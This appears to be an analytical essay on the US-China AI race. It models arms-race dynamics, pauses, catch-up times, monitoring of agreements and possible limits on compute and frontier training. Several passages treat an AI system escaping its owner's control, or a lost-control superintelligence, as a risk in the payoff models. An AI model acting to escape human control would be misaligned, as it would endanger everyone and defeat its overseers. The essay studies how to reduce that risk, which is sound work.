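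Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead in AI could achieve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined as AI that can do most or all of the tasks people can. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a first strike, or block a nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a plan in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other delivery systems. The usual contest function therefore exaggerates what a lead in AI would win against a nuclear power.

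Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. In the modified Richardson condition, ρ + mk < a, m is the share of the rival's stock that looks threatening. If a government cannot tell a rival's commercial data centres from its military ones, m may be close to 1, even if the rival's armed forces use very little of the computing.

### Who is reacting to whom?

Companies, not governments, are paying for most of the data centres. The Bennett School essay describes them as a few large firms fighting for market share, and argues that observers mistake this for a contest between the firms' countries. An American company that orders chips because another has done so is reacting to a domestic rival, not to China. Spending would probably have grown quickly even if China had no AI industry, just as Britain double-tracked its railways without a land frontier to defend.

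Foreign rivalry is easier to see where it conflicts with profit. American limits on chip exports reduce American firms' sales in China, so profit alone cannot explain them. Both governments also have national plans for AI. So k probably explains a good deal of the policy on chips and much less of the spending on data centres. Fear of China may still raise that spending indirectly, by making politicians more willing to approve power plants or relax rules. A plot of the two countries' investment could not separate rivalry from profit, for the same reason that a plot of railway mileage could not.

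### When would a lead become lasting?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc after AGI arrives. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its technology (T), in how widely it deploys AI (D), and in the capital it has accumulated, including AI hardware (H). Each lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

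The leader starts with an advantage that lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, while there is enough hardware, the leads change as follows:

dT/dt = λ₁T + βD

dD/dt = γT + λ₂D

dH/dt = μY + λ₃H

Each λ is a lead's effect on itself. A negative λ₁ means a technology lead fades as the follower copies it, and a positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build even better AI. β is learning from use, and γ, which Sytsma writes as ρ, is the extra deployment that better technology makes possible. Y is the income gap, and μ is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware.

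If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, Y is T + D. If it adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear. When the deployment lead outgrows the hardware lead, hardware becomes the limit, so H replaces D in the first equation and in the income gap, and an extra term slows the growth of D.

With ample hardware, the blocs converge if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βγ

The second applies Richardson's stability condition to a new setting and requires the forces that make leads fade to outweigh the loop between technology and deployment. In the examples below, deployment leads fade at 20 per cent a year, and the leader starts with T and D both at 0.2, which gives it about one and a half times the follower's income.

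| Effect of technology lead on itself, λ₁ | β and γ (each) | Income ratio after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 67 |

In the second row, the gap grows even though each lead would fade on its own. In the third row, self-improving technology makes the gap grow even though the other links are weak. Sytsma calls either pattern a decisive economic advantage because the gap widens faster than the follower can close it. A large outside shock or early action could still change the outcome.

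Scarce hardware does not guarantee convergence. If a technology lead fades by itself, the gap still grows when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Here the leader's extra income buys hardware, the hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. On Sytsma's scale, AI investment of about 2.5 per cent of GDP, roughly the current American figure, corresponds to a μ of 0.025. At that μ, if technology and hardware leads both fade at 20 per cent a year, β would have to exceed 1.4, which is above the highest value Sytsma considers. If both leads fade at only 10 per cent a year, a β of 0.3 would be enough. So the answer depends mostly on how quickly rivals catch up.

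### What do the simulations assume?

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in only about a fifth of the runs, and in half of them the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. This sounds like strong evidence for lasting dominance, but much of it follows from one range. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. The approximate breakdown is:

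| Assumption about a technology lead | Runs | Gap closes (%) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces itself | 2,500 | 0 | 78 |
| Fades | 1,500 | 56 | 5 |

The shares in the table are therefore more informative than the totals. They show what would follow from each assumption, but not which assumption is right.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. Since software normally improves by about 1.4 log points a year, this gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this is a fixed amount added to the lead each year, whereas the model uses it as the rate at which the lead compounds.

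A fixed addition of about 0.5 a year would take nearly nine years to produce a hundredfold lead in technology. If research were only twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the same formula would give 0.175 a year, and the lead would take 26 years. This comparison is only rough, because METR did not measure the same thing as Sytsma's formula.

The model makes other strong assumptions. It assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work and stays under human control. It also assumes that the blocs do not trade or form alliances, and that catching up does not get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing without limit. If people remained useful alongside AI, the blocs would diverge at a different speed, but this would not necessarily stop them from diverging.

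A hundredfold gap in 20 years requires the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Nothing in the productivity data yet resembles that. At that rate, a leader that started level with its rival would be 57 per cent ahead in about two years, instead of the 23 years it takes with a growth advantage of 2 points. If military strength kept pace with income, the rivals would have little time to renegotiate.

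The results also give the follower a reason to act early. In one set of simulations, it waits until the leader is five times as rich and then restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its research. The strongest version prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where technology leads fade, but only 12 per cent of those where they reinforce themselves. Acting sooner works better, but the evidence of a runaway lead would then be weaker, and such measures could themselves provoke a war. (Today's American chip controls are the reverse case, in which the leader restricts the follower.)

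### Does leading matter more than spreading?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than from inventing them first. Sytsma's equations allow for this, because technology (T) and deployment (D) count equally towards income. If the leader's technology is twice as good but the follower gets twice as much effective work out of deployment, their incomes are the same.

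CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the United States and China as making different bets. American investors expect large gains from the most advanced models, while China focuses more on using cheaper models in factories and consumer services. It is not clear that China is ahead even in adoption. In a July 2024 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 per cent in the United States.

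Other measures of diffusion are also mixed, and neither China nor the United States has a general lead. In 2024 China had more than 2 million factory robots in operation and the United States had fewer than 400,000, but three American companies hold over half of the world cloud computing market. It would be more useful to compare how much extra output each country gets from the AI it uses, but the evidence on that is still weak.

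By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed American models. This short lag suggests that followers catch up quickly, but the gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the frontier starts to move twice as fast and the follower stays six months behind, the capability gap doubles.

AI technology also spreads between the United States and China. Airbnb uses an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and Chinese technology companies raise money from American investors. CSIS concludes that each country depends on parts of the other's system. The idea of two closed blocs therefore describes AI poorly today, though further trade restrictions would make it more accurate.

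### Is it an arms race?

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and not a weapon. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their industries, but that is not an arms race in the traditional sense. Scharre still warns that governments that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing and deploy unsafe military systems, and that faster warfare could be harder to control or stop.

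The Bennett School essay objects to the phrase for economic reasons. The phrase makes AI sound like a contest that one country can win only if another loses, when many countries could gain. It also encourages smaller powers to choose a side, when they would do better to find their place in international supply chains.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, keeps the term "arms race" but distinguishes three types. Latent races are over resources such as chips, talent and computing power. Conventional races are over usable forces. In existential races, governments believe their survival is at stake. The thesis classifies AI as mainly a latent race with elements of the other two, and it associates latent races most closely with paths to war. It also warns that talk of an arms race can help create one.

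Other strategists accept the phrase "arms race". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that an "AI arms race" could motivate states and companies to set common rules. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps, however, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees the most dangerous time as a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival is.

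Scharre's first point, that AI is not a weapon, does not settle whether there is an arms race. A railway is not a weapon either, but it can be part of an arms race if a state builds it partly because its rival does. By that definition, military AI programmes and export controls probably belong to an arms race between the United States and China, but most data centres probably don't. Calling the whole industry an arms race would overstate k and give too little weight to profit as a motive.

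Some models treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an incentive of this kind among companies. People can check only a limited amount of AI output, so a company can gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, while much of the risk falls on others.

Suppose two developers can each gain 3 by releasing an unchecked AI system, and each release causes an expected loss of 2 to both of them. Each developer is 1 better off releasing, whatever the other does. But if both release, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, whereas each gets 0 if both hold back. If the loss from each release were only 1, both would get 3 − 2 = 1 by releasing and would rightly prefer that to both holding back. If the loss were 4, neither would want to release. The contest is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the loss from each release is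 less than the gain but more than half of it.

Whether AI fits that description therefore depends on the size of the risks as well as the benefits, and people who disagree about the risks may be playing different games. The risk is also new. A competitor's badly built railway posed little danger to anyone else, but an AI system that escapes control could endanger others.

### What carries over from railways and shipyards?

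| Feature | Railways before 1914 | Shipyards | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Travellers, shippers, savers, governments | Shipowners, navies, state banks | Customers, technology companies, lenders |
| Time to build | About 4 years for Russia's strategic lines | 2–3 years for a battleship | 1–6 years for a data centre, 2–7 for a chip factory |
| Working life | Decades | Decades | A few years for chips |
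| Can a rival copy it? | Only by building its own | Slowly, often under licence | Almost at once, if it can get the model |
| Does it help to build the next one? | Very little | Yes, through experience | Yes, through experience and automated research |

The building times for AI, rounded to whole years, come from the projects Sytsma uses to set the model's ranges. They are similar to those for railways and warships, so a rival has time to see a large campus under construction and estimate when it will open, as German generals did with Russian track. But the rival can't see a better training method, which may make computers that are already running far more capable.

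Copying changes how much a developer gains from leading. Russia could not copy the German railway network, but a company can run its main rival's open-weight model and pay only for the computing. Such a model is like the missing line through the Vosges, which either army could have used. Releasing it may bring the developer customers and influence, but it also gives the rival the same tool.

Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it for millions of users or to train its successor. Hardware is therefore the part of AI that most resembles a shipyard. It is expensive, slow to build and concentrated in a few places, and commercial customers pay for capacity that a government could take over in a crisis. Bombing a data centre can also destroy its chips, while copies of the model stored elsewhere survive.

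## What would an agreement to restrain AI have to achieve?

A cap on data centres would reduce civilian output on both sides, as a cap on railways would have done, and that makes restraint hard to sustain. But if racing to build more capable AI makes it more likely that a system escapes its owner's control, and the resulting disaster would hit everyone, each side has a reason for restraint that governments building railways before 1914 did not have.

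### How much difference would a shared danger make?

In the repeated game, each state consumes 1 per period under a ban and p per period in a race. Let D be the loss each also expects in every period of racing, from accidents, misuse or AI systems that nobody can control. A 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster as bad as losing 25 years' consumption would make D 0.25. The race is now worth only p − D, so restraint holds if

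δ ≥ 1/(2 − p + D)

where δ is again the weight a state gives to the next period. This is a simple extension of the earlier game, not a published model. The table gives the lowest δ at which restraint holds:

| Consumption in the race, p | No danger | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | none | 0.95 | 0.77 |

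When p is 0.75, a danger of 0.25 lowers the threshold from 0.80 back to 0.67, the figure for pure weapons. In the bottom row, a safe race would make both states richer, so neither would want a limit. The danger makes a limit sustainable if the states are patient.

All this works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that estimates D at zero still needs a δ of 0.80 in the second row, however frightened its rival is. The true size of the risk affects the calculation only through each government's estimate of it.

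The danger may also discourage cheating directly. If a state that builds in secret immediately exposes itself to the same loss, the threshold in the example falls further, to 0.60. If that loss were as large as the entire gain from cheating, the state would have no reason to cheat, even if nobody could punish it.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in roughly that position over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two assumptions from those who favour a race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then try to show that anyone who accepts these assumptions should not want to race.

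A state that expected a rival's AI project to defeat its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project succeeded. Secrecy would not solve this, because a state that could not keep up by stealing the research would have more reason to attack. A decisive advantage also requires progress too sudden for other states to catch up, which gives developers little chance to learn how to control what they have built. Even a superintelligence under firm control would give the few people running it enough power to overthrow democracy at home.

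Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

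The conclusion depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself. If it were worth 11, no level of confidence would justify restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects to win quickly and keep control of the result may well think the payoff is closer to 11 than to 2.

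In another of their examples, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it could control a superintelligence, and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about survival would build one, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

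The argument is a good answer to people who accept its first assumption, but a government may reject that assumption. If AI cannot defeat nuclear deterrence, as Fearon argues, or if its military benefits arrive gradually, winning the race would matter less and a rival would have less reason to attack, but the commercial reasons to keep building would remain. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary civilian AI, and therefore easier to inspect. That separation looks doubtful now that companies develop the most capable models as commercial products. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

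### When would self-interest favour a pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this question with two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C. A state that races while the other pauses is more likely to win.

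If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the state's chance of losing if both behave alike, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. (This σ is unrelated to output security.) With evenly matched states, a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the right side is 1.6. So neither state would break a mutual pause if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Their formulas give these thresholds at the same σ:

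| Leader's chance of winning (%) | Winner's advantage, W | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Mutual race is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When states are evenly matched, a pause and a race are both stable over a wide range of C, so the outcome depends on trust. That range disappears when one state is well ahead. The leader then prefers a pause to a race once C exceeds 2.9, but the laggard is harder to persuade because it has a small chance of winning and can improve it by cutting corners.

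All four thresholds for a pause are low. Leaders who thought a race carried a 15 per cent chance of anything like human extinction would surely put C above 3.1. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving in this direction, citing an open letter with over 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and the polls don't measure the views of Chinese leaders. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

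The low thresholds depend on the model's assumption that a state gains speed only by accepting danger, so a small risk brings only a little speed. If racing gave the same boost with a 1 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, the threshold for equally matched states would rise from 1.6 to about 38. A government that thinks its engineers can move fast and stay fairly safe would be much harder to persuade.

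In this model, a "pause" also ends with one side winning, but with no chance of disaster, so the states are choosing between careful and careless development. Because each state chooses only once, the model cannot show what happens if one agrees to pause and then cheats.

### How long could a pause last?

A government that has stopped improving its AI models needs enough time to respond if its rival secretly starts again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that time shrinks during a pause. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models but continue safety research. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up rather than six. This is because it had been getting 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it would have less left to learn as the gap closed.

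Meanwhile, both countries keep installing chips, even though the visible gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the follower's capacity for research doubles every year. On those assumptions, a secret programme that began after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

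Less time to respond means that each side has to watch the other more closely. Let w be the follower's catch-up time in months and m the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, so the chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example each country gets 2.5 from a pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from a race. Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

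At the start, a 32 per cent chance of exposure within the 12-month catch-up time is enough to deter cheating, because a country loses twice as much if its cheating fails as it gains if it succeeds. But monitoring at rate m costs each country 27 times m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. That limits m to 0.056. This rate is too low to deter cheating once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

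| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the planned 36 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

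Gan wrote the paper partly to test "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause for five years starting in 2035. With the example's numbers, a pause that long would require much cheaper monitoring or some limit on the growth of computing power.

Gan chose those numbers for illustration, and they treat AI research as an expense, like missile building. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from a pause, 0.6 is saved development cost. If customers paid for the research, so that racing cost no more than pausing, the gain would drop to 0.9 and cheating would be more tempting. The agreement would then need a catch-up time of 26.8 months, when only 12 are available, and it could not start unless monitoring cost less than half of what Gan assumes. Any civilian output lost in the pause would make an agreement even harder to achieve.

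The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating is worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something, such as extracting concessions.

The shared danger has opposing effects on an agreement to pause. In the scenario behind the model, an unrestrained race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. That makes a pause very valuable, but it also means that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If the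 risk is only 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

A pause is worthwhile only if developers use it well and the danger ends once someone reaches the final milestone. If the first country to reach it can make the other's AI safe too, a two-year pause by both sides cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent. If the other country instead carries on and takes its own risks, the chance is 79 per cent.

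### What could governments limit?

In Gan's account, a pause can last only so long because computing power keeps growing during it. Capping computing power would remove that time limit, but civilian customers use the same chips. Other possible restrictions would cost less and reveal less.

| What the agreement limits | Civilian output lost | What outsiders could check | Time needed to break out |
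|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Large, and growing every year | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use | Years for new data centres, less with hidden chips |
| Training of more capable models | Whatever better models would have added | Little without access to the developers | Months, and fewer as computing power grows |
| Particular military uses | Almost none | Very little in peacetime | Perhaps hours, through a change of software |
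| Nothing, but the parties share information | None | Whether reports match other evidence | No limit to break |

#### Computing power

Under Plan A, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited centres. Satellites can already detect the largest sites, and Katzke and Futerman suggest adding whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into the chips. Counting chips would also show inspectors which buildings their side could bomb, though satellites already reveal much of that.

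If computing power would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, a two-year freeze would leave each country with only a sixteenth of what it would have had. A cap on chips also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with each one. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from this kind of efficiency.

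#### Frontier capability

Existing services would keep running if developers stopped training more capable models. In Gan's baseline, a developer uses half its computing power for research on capability, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. Halting capability research could therefore double the computing power available to customers, although they would be limited to existing models. But training models and serving customers use the same chips, so an inspector has to know what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

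*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) suggests embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, with access like an employee's. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has begun to do this. The arrangement seems workable between companies in one country, and banks already accept supervisors on similar terms. Between the United States and China, the transparency-security trade-off would be acute, because an evaluator who could spot a hidden training run would probably also see how to copy it. Evaluators would reveal less if they could report only whether a developer had complied, but each government would then have to trust their reports.

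Leading AI companies have begun to propose limits themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says that it lost some ground to competitors by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

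The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), supports this measure by arguing that much of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He also publishes OpenAI's scores, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

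Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Anthropic's chief scientist replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's figures too and offers to work on shared measures, but warns that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems and writing working code. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. The naval powers had the same problem after 1922, when a cap on battleships moved the competition to cruisers. Perplexity may be useful as one of several measures, but a treaty that limited only perplexity would probably fail.

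Another approach is to set legal speed limits that stop AI from improving itself without restraint, as Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company would otherwise produce a new model every 90 days and made no progress during the wait, 14 days would slow it by about 13 per cent and 60 to 90 days by 40 to 50 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

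Most of these proposals start with companies, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them would need government support to be legal. But rules that bind only the leading country could backfire. In one of Gan's simulations, only the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk. The ceiling slows the leader just as its models become dangerous, the follower catches up, and the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The result depends on Gan's assumptions that the follower keeps racing and does less safety research, but it is a reason not to treat a domestic rule as a substitute for an agreement.

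#### Military uses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might prohibit or regulate particular uses. In their reading of history, limits work best when the rule is simple, states can comply with it and check on each other, and few countries have to agree. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held up well, while attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime.

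A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch, for example, would be simple and would not restrict civilian uses of AI. It would also be nearly impossible to verify, because a missile system may look the same from outside whether a person or software makes the decision. Governments might follow the rule anyway because they fear what their own machines could do. Restricting military uses would not remove the danger that a developer loses control of a model in training, so it would leave most of D in place.

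#### Information

The United States and China have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

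Sharing information doesn't restrain anyone by itself, but it may help mainly by changing what governments believe, since the shared danger supports restraint only if both sides take it seriously. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American company's warnings about AI, which might be a ploy to slow China down. A detailed account of an accident that Chinese engineers could reproduce would be harder to dismiss. But if the shared information showed that AI was safer than expected, the case for restraint would weaken, and governments that want a limit should be prepared for that.

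The most promising way to set an effective limit is probably to halt frontier training or cap its pace, and to support that with a count of chips. The count would not show whether a country was cheating, but it would show how quickly cheating could succeed. The two sides could then tighten inspections as computing power grew, instead of relying on a standard designed for the conditions at the start.

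### What would the leader give in return?

The laggard may need compensation for accepting second place. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold for a pause from 3.1 to 1.9. The leader could reduce this advantage by promising to share the gains from superintelligence, if the laggard believed the promise.

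Gan's game gives a rough idea of how large a payment to the follower would need to be. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the strategic control at stake in a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.8. If the leader also pays the follower 0.2 for complying, which is an addition to Gan's game, the agreement can again hold until about month 18.9. The payment is well worth making for the leader, which keeps 2.48 before monitoring costs, compared with the 1.12 it would expect from a race.

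The kind of concession the leader offers matters more than its size. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety but keep its controls on chip exports, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This resembles the low-technology trap, in which a leader withholds a technology that its rival would use for arms. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Sharing research would presumably shorten it and leave the leader less time to respond to cheating, which gives the leader a further reason to withhold technology.

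Sharing what AI produces is less risky. The leader could offer new medicines, or cheap access to models that run on its own computers, without handing over chips or anything the follower could copy. But the follower would have to accept that the leader could cut off access. That kind of dependence can be dangerous, as it was in 1941, when Japan attacked the United States after losing its supply of American oil.

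Safety research is the easiest thing to share. Gan's agreement lasts more than six months longer if the follower matches the leader's safety research, and this does not help the follower catch up. In practice, safety research is not as easy to separate from military capability, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

A promise to share the gains after winning faces the commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive advantage would no longer need the loser's consent. Regular payments during the pause are more credible because the follower can start racing again if the payments stop. For that threat to work, the follower has to keep enough chips and engineers to restart quickly, but it could also use them to cheat.
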